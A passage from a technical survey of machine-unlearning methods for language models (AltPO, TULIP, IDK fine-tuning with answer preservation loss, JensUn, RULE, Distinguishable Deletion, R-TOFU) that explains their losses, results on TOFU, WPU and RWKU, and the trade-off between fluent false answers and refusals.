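### Why averaging reduces invented facts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone asks the original model where a stranger was born, and it gives a probability of 0.7 to some town and 0.3 to saying it has no information. The town differs from name to name. A teacher built from one name gives the town the highest probability, so the student learns to state a false birthplace. Averaging over 20 names gives each town a probability of only 0.035, while saying it has no information stays at 0.3 and becomes the most likely answer.

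Liu and colleagues varied the number of names, with 30 runs for each setting. More names led to fewer invented facts, both when the teacher answered the questions and when the trained student did. The results also varied less between runs. The student had trained only on encyclopedia articles, which never contain "I don't know", so its uncertainty must have transferred from one kind of text to another.

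### Results on real people and invented authors

To test targeted unlearning, Liu and colleagues built WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), a dataset about 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities because facts about them appear in so many places that removing those facts would damage the model. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and they kept only those that Llama-2-7B-chat could already answer. This left 476 questions about the targets, 1,826 about other subjects linked from their pages, and 493 about famous people. WPU has no retain model because the facts come from Llama 2's original training, so Liu and colleagues instead score whether answers are sensible, whether they leave out the true facts and whether they admit ignorance.

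They report that the 20-name version answered more than 90% of questions about the targets by saying the information was unavailable. The table gives GPT-4's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 also judged the answers and largely agreed with GPT-4.

| Method | Quality of answers | Share saying information is unavailable | Protection of true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
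| NPO | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Who's Harry Potter (name changes only) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues, 1 name | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 names | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The share for gradient ascent shows why the middle column should be read with the first. A judge that must choose between "answered" and "unavailable" will often label gibberish "unavailable". The two versions by Liu and colleagues differ little on that measure here, and averaging helped more when the model had to forget only two people.

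The methods produced different answers to a question about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the letter V. The Who's Harry Potter version described him as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer, and the one-name version as a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. With 20 names, the model's answer was an apology that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. This refusal is surprising because the method began as a way of producing plausible text, and nobody had trained the model to refuse.

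On TOFU, the method also had to handle the titles of invented books. A reader can guess from the title *Shale Stories* that the book is probably about shale, and a retain model could make the same guess. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced titles with others of similar meaning, such as *Slate Tales*. On the 10% task, both versions of their method used no retain data and had the best forget quality of the methods they compared. Most of the others, including Who's Harry Potter, stayed below the threshold of 0.05. On the 5% task, NPO had better forget quality than their method but lower model utility.

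The one-name version was closer to the retain model than the 20-name version. Averaging over names gives true and false answers similar probabilities, whereas a retain model strongly favors some answers even about authors missing from its training data. One name is therefore better for imitating a model that never saw the data, including its made-up answers, while 20 names are better for getting the model to answer more often that it doesn't know.

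A later test shows that the method's results depend heavily on its implementation. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the method to WPU with Llama 3.1 8B. They had the original model write whole passages about unrelated people, then put the target's name into them. The resulting model's answers included false claims that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany and that Varchi came from New York City. They also placed the town of Rantzau in the state of New York, although the method should not have changed answers about the town. Sun and colleagues conclude that such methods add false knowledge without removing the true knowledge. However, their version trains on one other person's story at a time, so the invented answers are roughly what one would expect from the experiments on the number of names.

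### How AltPO obtains its alternative answers

Mekala and colleagues show the model a question from the forget set with its true answer, and ask for another version with plausible changes to the facts. This doesn't require knowing which words in the answer are sensitive. Because they sample at random, the same prompt gives different alternatives each time.

One TOFU question is about what the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, do for a living. In the original answer, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. In the alternatives, the father is a florist, a chef, a dentist or an audiologist, and the mother is a chef, a scientist, a financial advisor or a veterinarian. Two of the five alternatives are identical, so sampling five times doesn't guarantee five different answers.

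The model that writes the alternatives still contains the true information and might include some of it in them. Mekala and colleagues therefore also tried alternatives from a base Llama 2 model that had never been trained on TOFU. Forget quality was about the same (0.71 versus 0.74), and the share of sensible answers was slightly higher. In practice, a developer could use another company's model or an older checkpoint.

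### The loss

The training uses DPO, the method from which NPO was derived, with the alternative $y_a$ as the preferred answer and the original $y_f$ as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AltPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_a\mid x;\theta)}{p(y_a\mid x;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_f\mid x;\theta)}{p(y_f\mid x;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

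The first average is over forget-set questions and their alternatives, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first fraction measures how much more likely the alternative has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the original answer. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. The last term is the usual retain term.

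If $z$ is the difference between the two logarithms, the gradient has a weight of $2(1-\sigma(\beta z))$. This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as $z$ grows, much as in NPO. It shrinks slowly at the values of $\beta$ that Mekala and colleagues tried, which went up to 0.1. At 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 after the alternative has become ten times more likely and the original ten times less likely.

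The formula also shows why similar answers do less damage. The original answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents and one of its alternatives both begin "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are". The model gives these words the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out in the difference, and training acts only on the words that follow. NPO has no alternative answer, so nothing cancels, and it lowers the probability of the ordinary words along with the facts. When the preferred answer is "I don't know", almost nothing cancels either. Mekala and colleagues make the related argument that a stock reply is so unlike the model's own answers that learning it requires larger changes to the weights.

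### Several alternatives and negative feedback

If each question had only one alternative answer, the model would learn to state that falsehood confidently. Mekala and colleagues use five per question and cut the passes over the data from ten to two, which keeps the total amount of training the same. They measured self-confidence as the probability the model assigns to its own answers on the forget set. The results are for the 10% TOFU task.

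| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retain model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training on five alternative answers instead of one raises forget quality a great deal, probably because TOFU compares the true answer with several false ones, and training on one false answer does little to make the others more likely. With ten alternatives, the model becomes much less confident than the retain model, and forget quality drops but stays above the threshold. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that spreading probability over 20 names moved the model further from the retain model.

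A self-confidence of 0.78 is still fairly high. Mekala and colleagues suggest adding a separate filter to withhold answers the model is unsure of, but they didn't test one. However, the model doesn't seem to have just memorised a replacement. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents after unlearning, it answered that her father was an actor and her mother a military officer. None of the five alternatives the paper prints for this question contains that answer.

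Mekala and colleagues also removed the negative half of the loss, the part that lowers the probability of the original answer. The next table gives both figures where their tables differ on the share of sensible answers (forget utility).

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives only, ordinary loss | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.87 or 0.97 |
| Alternatives only, DPO-style loss | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.95 or 0.98 |
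| Alternatives plus gradient ascent on the original | 0.14 | 0.48 or 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 or 0.88 |

Training on alternatives alone gives fluent answers but almost no forgetting by TOFU's standard. The model learns the new answer, but the old one remains far more probable than in a retain model. Adding plain gradient ascent produces forgetting but ruins about half the answers. Only the DPO-style loss produces both forgetting and fluent answers. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), a separate analysis of gradients, also finds that training on new answers overwrites the old ones without erasing them, and that it removes knowledge only in the early phase of training.

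Mekala and colleagues describe the first row of the table as close to Eldan and Russinovich's approach, which makes it surprising that Liu and colleagues' method produced such strong forgetting on TOFU without a negative term. The difference probably comes from the text each method trains on. Liu and colleagues' teacher gives a full set of probabilities at every position in the original text, and just before the true fact it makes the true word unlikely. This provides negative feedback without a separate term for it. Training on alternative answers alone lacks this feedback because it does not use the original answer.

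Mekala and colleagues acknowledge that AltPO is designed for question-answer pairs and would need changes to handle documents. They also note that its answers sometimes change the name of the person in the question, which accounts for the points it loses in forget utility. They leave open whether a model should make up an answer at all, and regard AltPO as a first step that developers could follow with further training.

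### Tests on real people and reasoning models

*OpenUnlearning* has since added AltPO to its standard methods, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared it with five others on Llama 3.2 3B. On all three TOFU tasks, AltPO, NPO and a simplified version of NPO achieved much better forget quality than methods that only change the prompt.

Making models forget real people has been harder than making them forget invented authors. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AltPO and related methods on RWKU, a benchmark of 200 public figures. On Llama 3 8B, AltPO forgot more than any other method, but accuracy on questions that unlearning should not have affected fell from 92% to 53%, compared with a fall to 73% for NPO. The model also made up more answers on unrelated topics. Mekala and colleagues had expected the retain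 term to prevent this. The general formula that Ye and colleagues give for such methods has no retain term, which may explain part of the damage.

Ye and colleagues also question the use of conflicting alternatives. If one training passage says Stephen King was born in Beijing and another says Tokyo, they push the model's weights in different directions. When they compared the gradients from pairs of passages, nearly half the pairs of false passages had opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. They then wrote 500 passages about each person from one consistent false biography. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 49% to 38%, with almost no change on other questions. Mixing in just 10% conflicting passages removed the benefit.

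This result may not count against AltPO's use of five alternatives, because the experiment used ordinary training on passages, with no negative feedback, and measured only whether the model still gave the true answer. A model trained on 500 passages that place King's birth in Beijing will presumably give that answer confidently, which using several alternatives should prevent.

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, extend both ideas to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer and can reveal the forgotten fact there. They start from a causal graph inspired by Liu and colleagues and try to cut the forget set's influence on both the reasoning and the answer. The model first writes a false answer and then a chain of thought that leads to it. In each round of preference training, this pair is the preferred response and the current model's own response to the same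 question is the rejected one, so the rejected responses change as the model does.

Li, Chen and Ding also found that positive examples aren't enough. After a warm-up on the false answers alone, the model had forgotten almost nothing. On a reasoning version of TOFU's 10% task, the full method lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 62% to 59%, whereas NPO lowered it to zero. On questions about real people, accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on the forget set and stayed at about 80% on the retain set. The paper describes the removal as complete, but these figures don't support that, and the chains of thought still leaked a good deal of the forgotten information.

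### Plausible answers without alternatives

All of these methods require writing or generating replacement text. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) produces similar answers without replacement text by changing the model's activations at the layer where its answer is determined.

Kim and colleagues located this layer by transplanting activations between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on all of TOFU and one trained without the forget set. They gave both models the same question, replaced the second model's activations for the current token at one layer with the first model's, and let the second model finish the calculation. On its own, the second model predicted the next token of the forgotten answers correctly 61% of the time, because much of any answer is ordinary English. With the transplant, it reached 100%. Its later layers could produce the right word even though it was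 not trained on the facts, which means that an earlier layer had already determined the answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt the formation of the answer and leave the later layers, which only turn it into words, unchanged.

The layer where formation ends differs widely from one input to the next, whereas RMU changes the same layer for every input. A developer has no retain model for the transplant, so TULIP estimates the layer with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. The estimate is the first layer from which the true token is the top prediction and stays there. If $h$ is the normalised activation at that layer and $w_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the true token $t$, the forget loss is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

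$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\langle h, w_t\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles, so that the activation no longer favours the true token. Pushing further would raise the loss again, so TULIP has a stopping point, unlike gradient ascent. A retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values at every layer.

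On Llama 3.1 8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89 on TOFU's 5% task and 0.72 on the 10% task, where NPO scored 0.24 and 0.00. On the 3B model, TULIP reached only 0.16 on the 10% task. Kim and colleagues didn't compare TULIP with AltPO.

One question asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi in 1975, who is Hina Ameen. The retain model, which was trained without the forget set, and the TULIP model both invented the name Anaya Jehangir. This is probably because the later layers produce whatever the model would have guessed next once the true token loses its advantage. Kim and colleagues say that TULIP often gives answers like the retain model's, but they support this with a few printed examples and don't score the fluency of its answers.

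## Training the model to say it does not know

AltPO and TULIP produce answers that are fluent but often false. A model could instead say that it doesn't know. Averaging over 20 names produced such replies as a side effect, but most researchers train for them directly by pairing forget-set questions with answers such as "I don't know" (IDK).

### The case for refusal

With an IDK target, the developer chooses the model's answer in advance. Imitating a retain model is a less definite goal, because nobody has a retain model for a real chatbot, and Yuan and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how one would answer questions about the forgotten topic. On TOFU, where training a retain model takes little compute, they found that its answers to such questions were mostly made up. For example, it answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. GPT-4o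 judged 74% of its answers to forget-set questions to be hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. A method that imitated this model perfectly would therefore hallucinate about as often on these questions.

Those falsehoods could harm the people whom unlearning is meant to protect. Someone might ask a company to remove their data, only for its chatbot to start giving wrong details about them. Yuan and colleagues point out that the person can't tell whether unlearning caused the errors or they are ordinary mistakes. Other people may believe the errors and repeat them, and correcting them could mean publishing the facts the person wanted removed. A refusal avoids these problems because it contains no claims about the person. Users also understand refusals, since chatbots already decline some questions.

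Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, object that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything forgets well, in a sense, but is useless. Most of the research on refusal is therefore about getting the model to refuse only questions about the forgotten topic. Maini and colleagues also point out that a refusal doesn't show whether the information is still in the model.

### IDK fine-tuning

The simplest method pairs each forget-set question with a reply drawn at random from a list of 100 and trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way. *Distinguishable Deletion* prints examples of such replies, including "I'm not sure" and "I'm drawing a blank on that one". If $D_{\mathrm{IDK}}$ is the list and $y'$ a reply from it, the loss is

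$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y'\sim D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\big[-\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

This method uses the usual prediction loss with new answers, so the loss has a lower bound. If the 100 replies are all different and equally common, the best general strategy is to give each a probability of 1/100, for an average loss of log 100, or about 4.6. Gradient ascent has no such bound. Every target is also a well-formed sentence, so nothing in the training teaches the model to write gibberish.

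The formula doesn't include the old answer. On the 1% TOFU task, Yuan and colleagues found that IDK fine-tuning cut the word overlap between the model's replies and the true answers to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average probability of each token in the true answer, given the tokens before it, was still 0.72. The model no longer starts the answer, but it would probably continue it if someone else wrote the first few words, which is one reason to suspect that refusals can be shallow.

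### The DPO variant

Direct preference optimization can train on both the refusal and the true answer, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is AltPO's forget term with a refusal in place of the alternative answer. On the 1% task it forgot less than IDK fine-tuning, even though it also lowers the probability of the true answer, which should make it forget more thoroughly. The average token of the true answer kept a probability of 0.84, and the word overlap was 0.36, so the model was still answering some of the questions.

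This is probably because the loss measures only changes from the original model. Suppose a particular refusal's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, while the true answer's probability stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the gradient drops to about 40% of its starting value, although the model would still almost never give that refusal. The IDK loss depends on the refusal's actual probability, so training with it keeps raising that probability until the refusal is likely.

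### Why refusals spread to other questions

TOFU's forget and retain questions have the same format and ask about the same kinds of facts. They differ only in the names of the invented authors and their books, so a model that learns to refuse questions about 20 of the authors can achieve a low loss by refusing questions about all 200.

The retain term should prevent this, but Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual retain terms protect against a different kind of damage. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the true answers to forget-set questions, which tends to lower the probability of the correct answers to retain questions too. Ordinary training on the retain set raises the probability of those correct answers again. A retain-KL penalty, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones, has a similar effect. IDK fine-tuning hardly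 changes the probability of the correct answers but raises the probability of a refusal, and neither retain term includes refusals whose probability it could lower.

On the 5% task, a model trained with IDK fine-tuning and an ordinary retain term gave a high probability to most words of the correct answers to retain questions, but still replied that it didn't know. The average token of the correct answer had a probability of 0.74, while the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers was 0.01.

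Ordinary training on a correct answer makes refusals slightly less likely, because the probabilities of the possible first tokens must sum to one. But the first token or two determine whether the model answers or refuses, while the loss adds up every token. In a 30-token answer, 29 of the loss terms are for tokens that come after a correct beginning. The model can therefore have a low loss on nearly all of the retain terms and still refuse.

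### The answer preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues' solution is to put the refusals into the retain term. For each retain question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they draw a refusal $y'$ from the same list of 100 and minimise the answer preservation (AP) loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r,\; y'\sim D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)\right]$$

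It resembles DPO with the roles reversed, so the correct answer is now the preferred reply and the refusal is the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference model, because it compares the probabilities of the two replies only with each other, not with their values in the original model.

To see how it behaves, write $M$ for the logarithm of $p(y'\mid x;\theta)/p(y\mid x;\theta)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-a) = \log(1+e^{a})$, the loss for one example is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta M})$. Differentiating this gives the gradient of $M$ multiplied by $e^{\beta M}/(1+e^{\beta M})$, so the full gradient is

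$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big)\Big],\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p(y\mid x;\theta)}{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it lowers the probability of the refusal and raises the probability of the correct answer. The weight $W$ sets the strength of this effect.

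Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, if the correct answer to a retain question has a probability of 0.1 and a refusal has a probability of $10^{-11}$, the ratio of the two is $10^{10}$. Raised to the power 0.1, this is 10, so $W$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. If training on the forget set raises the refusal's probability to $10^{-6}$, $W$ grows to 0.24. When the refusal is as likely as the correct answer, $W$ is 0.5. The protection is weak while the model is answering properly and gets stronger as it begins to refuse. It fades once the refusal is unlikely again, so lowering the refusal's probability doesn't make training diverge the way gradient ascent does.

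The full objective adds this term to the IDK loss. Training then makes the same 100 replies more likely after forget-set questions and less likely after retain-set questions. To satisfy both terms, the model has to rely on the differences between the two sets of questions, which on TOFU are mainly the names.

### Results on TOFU

Yuan and colleagues tested the objective on Llama-2-7B-chat. They define model utility as the harmonic mean of six scores, including measures of word overlap, meaning and factual consistency, on the retain set, real authors and world facts. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five of these scores on the forget set. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each cell in the table gives utility, then forget efficacy.

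| Objective | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO variant + ordinary retain term | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| IDK + ordinary retain term | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| IDK + AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

The damage is smaller than the zeros suggest, because a harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any one of its scores is. A model that refuses everything gets a factual consistency score of zero even if it still has all the knowledge. But that knowledge doesn't help a user who gets "I don't know" in reply to every question about authors. Replacing the ordinary retain term with AP fixes most of the problem and barely reduces forgetting. Yuan and colleagues report that AP also keeps utility high when combined with the DPO variant, and they saw the same benefit in an unlearning experiment about real people.

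The average utility of IDK + AP stayed steady, but its scores on retain questions fell. Between the 1% task and the 10% task, word overlap dropped from 0.88 to 0.71 and factual consistency from 0.92 to 0.63. Some higher scores on questions about real authors offset these drops. So refusals and errors still spread, but much more slowly.

In a harder test, researchers removed 10% of the TOFU data nine times in a row. Utility under IDK + AP declined in the last few rounds and ended near zero. The model still answered questions from the shrinking retain set well, but its answers about real authors and world facts got worse. Yuan and colleagues suspect that with few retain examples left, the model can easily make every correct answer in the set much likelier than a refusal. That would shrink $W$, so training would do little to discourage refusals elsewhere. When they topped up the retain set to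 2,000 examples with unrelated questions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, most of the decline disappeared. The AP loss evidently needs a retain set that is large and varied enough.

### JensUn's bounded loss

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trace the damage to the start of training. Before the first step, the model is identical to the original, so a retain term that penalises changes from the original has a gradient of zero. The loss that trains the model to predict a refusal is steepest at this point because the refusal is still very unlikely. The first updates are therefore large, and the retain term does not oppose them.

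Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their average $A$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,A),\qquad A=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is at most log 2, or about 0.69. In the forget term, $P$ holds the model's probabilities for the next token, and $Q$ puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal "No idea". The retain term uses the same divergence to compare the new and original models' predictions on the retain set.

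Singh and colleagues calculate the gradient of each loss with respect to the model's logits when the target token has probability $q$. The absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to $2(1-q)$ for the prediction loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Probability of the refusal token | Prediction loss | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
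| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

JensUn therefore starts with tiny updates. They grow as the refusal becomes more likely, and by then the model has changed enough for the retain term to counteract them. The small early updates did not stall training in the paper's experiments.

They tested JensUn on a new dataset about five little-known or moderately known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. They asked each question in 15 different wordings, with and without other answered questions before it, and counted it as forgotten only if the model failed every time. The results are for Llama 3.2 3B. The win rate compares the unlearned model's replies to general instructions with the original model's, and 0.50 means they are equally good.

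| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| KL divergence in place of JSD | 1% | 51% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

Both versions forget almost all of the target material, so the benefit of the bounded loss is that the model keeps more of its other knowledge. The model trained with JensUn refused or produced broken text in only 4.2% of its replies to questions on related topics that it should still answer.

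The results were more mixed on RWKU, the benchmark of public figures, where Singh and colleagues removed ten people from the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. Accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 79% to 6%, but accuracy on related questions also fell, from 61% to 42%. Plain refusal training left accuracy on related questions nearly unchanged, at 59%, but the model could still answer 75% of the questions about the people it was supposed to forget. The strict test explains some of this, since it counts a question as not forgotten if the model refuses eight wordings but answers the ninth. Still, the result shows that refusals do not always spread as widely as they do on TOFU, where plain refusal training affects almost all questions.

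JensUn's target also reads oddly, because Singh and colleagues repeat "No idea" to match the length of the original answer and cut off any excess. This trains the model towards an honest but hardly fluent reply. The win rate doesn't measure the fluency of these replies because it is based on general instructions, which don't cover the forgotten topics.

### Reinforcement learning at the boundary

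*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind NPO) addresses both how the model words a refusal and which questions it refuses. The method starts with a short round of IDK fine-tuning, then switches to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes several replies to each question, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

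The boundary questions come from the forget set. GPT-4o mini takes a question about Stephen King, say, and swaps in J. K. Rowling, leaving the rest of the question as it was. The two questions are then as similar as possible, but the model should refuse one and answer the other. With the settings used in the experiments, the reward for a reply $y$ is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,[\,y\text{ is a refusal}\,]+\tfrac12\,[\,y\text{ names the subject}\,] & \text{for forget-set questions}\\[4pt]\tfrac12\,[\,y\text{ is not a refusal}\,]+\tfrac12\,[\,y\text{ overlaps enough with the original answer}\,] & \text{for boundary questions}\end{cases}$$

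where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A refusal that mentions Stephen King by name earns the full point, while a bare "I don't know" earns half. This is how RULE gets refusals that respond to the question. The formula has a loophole, though, because a reply that names King and reveals everything about him also earns half a point. Only the larger reward for a refusal steers the model away from it.

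The first stage matters because without it the model almost never refuses. If none of its replies to a forget-set question is a refusal, reinforcement learning has no refusal to reinforce. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on RWKU, including results without the first stage. The forget and retain scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so a low forget score and a high retain score are better.

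| Model | Forget score | Naturalness | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| NPO + retain-KL | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| IDK fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without the first stage | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that boundary questions matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about other people from the benchmark's forget sets, the model began refusing almost everything. With well-chosen boundary questions, RULE needed only about 12% as much forget-set text and 8% as much retain text as the methods it was compared with.

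Naturalness is the average of an automatic judge's ratings for the readability, helpfulness and truthfulness of replies about the forgotten people. About four-fifths of RULE's lead over IDK fine-tuning comes from helpfulness, where RULE scored 72 and IDK fine-tuning 35. Both scored about 95 for truthfulness. The judge is told to lower the helpfulness rating when a reply leaks information, which is presumably why the original model scored only 26 for helpfulness despite answering most of the questions correctly. Some of RULE's gain in naturalness therefore counts its better forgetting a second time. Readability is a cleaner measure of the writing, and RULE scored nearly 100 on it, compared with 91 for IDK fine-tuning.

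### Refusals from outside the model

*Distinguishable Deletion* separates the two jobs. Training removes the knowledge, and a program outside the model then supplies the refusal. To decide when to step in, the program uses a quantity called free energy, which it calculates from the logits $z_v$ of all the possible next tokens $v$:

$$E=-\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v}$$

The energy is low when some tokens have very high logits, as they usually do when the model is confident of an answer. Training pushes the energy above one limit on forget-set answers and below another on retain answers, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. To set these limits, the method ranks the original model's logits at each position. The energy of the lower half is the limit for forget-set answers, and the energy of the upper half is the limit for retain answers.

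When the model later answers a question, the program averages the five highest energies among the tokens of its answer. If the average is above a threshold, the program shows the user a prepared refusal instead of the answer. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 3.2 3B, the threshold was 20.6 in negative energy, so answers below that value were refused. Forget-set answers reached at most 15.6, and retain answers were at least 23.9.

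Energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. In principle, a model could therefore cross the threshold without forgetting anything. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the probability of the true answers on the 10% task fell from 0.99 to 0.003.

The prepared refusals quote the user's question. GPT-5.2 wrote about a hundred of them, on the grounds that a stock "I don't know" is mechanical and unrelated to the question. One reply from the experiments reads: "Handling 'What professions do Hina Ameen's parents hold?' would violate established safeguards." This is relevant to the question, but instead of saying that the model doesn't know, it indicates that someone has restricted the topic. Other templates, chosen at random, cite copyright or privacy law. For a person who wanted to be removed from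 the model without drawing attention, "I don't know" might be better.

*Distinguishable Deletion* reports a linguistic quality score of 8.7 out of 10 for these refusals on the 10% task, compared with 7.5 for DPO, which gives short replies like "I'm not sure." The comparison isn't quite fair, because the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, reserve top relevance marks for refusals that include context from the question, as the templates do. A plausible answer that isn't a refusal can get at most 3 out of 10 for relevance, however well written it is.

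A refusal that comes from a separate program also works only if the developer runs that program. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without it and get the model's own answers. The other methods in this section train the refusal into the weights.

### Refusing after reasoning

With a reasoning model, a developer also has to decide what the chain of thought should contain. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added chains of thought to the TOFU questions, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result, and then compared three kinds of refusal. Direct IDK replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know". Answer IDK replaces only the answer and leaves the reasoning out of the loss. Reasoned IDK uses a chain of thought that tries to work through the question, expresses growing uncertainty, and concludes that the model can't answer. They generated the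 Reasoned IDK examples with GPT-4o, which they instructed not to make up facts.

On the 1% task, Reasoned IDK had the highest average score, 0.6045, compared with 0.5597 for Answer IDK and 0.4818 for Direct IDK. The average combines three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Refusal (1% task) | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
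| Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Answer IDK is very effective at keeping the forgotten facts out of the model's final answers, but the model still writes them out in its reasoning just before it says that it doesn't know. This makes the method unsuitable wherever users can read the reasoning. Direct IDK is less effective on the answers than one would expect from such a blunt instruction. Yoon and colleagues think a flat refusal leaves the model's old ways of reaching the answer intact, whereas a chain of thought that ends in doubt blocks them. The results fit this explanation but don't test it separately.

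The advantage of Reasoned IDK depends on giving the three scores equal weight, because it had the lowest utility of the three refusal methods on every task. Its lead over Direct IDK in average score also shrank as the forget set grew, from 0.12 on the 1% task to 0.05 on the 5% task and 0.01 on the 10% task. On the 10% task, gradient ascent on the reasoning alone averaged 0.45, higher than any of the refusal methods, including Reasoned IDK at 0.40. A reasoned refusal is therefore a promising way to forget a couple of authors, but there is less reason to prefer it for twenty, and all of these results come from one model with eight billion parameters.

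## Erasure of Language Memory and writing like a novice

Gandikota and colleagues designed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) to make a language model write about a forgotten topic as a novice would. For example, someone who has never studied virology can still write a coherent paragraph about viruses, although an expert would learn nothing from it. ELM compares the original model's predictions when a prompt calls it an expert with its predictions when the prompt calls it a novice, and trains the model towards the novice. They first posted the method in October 2024, revised the paper until July 2025, and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

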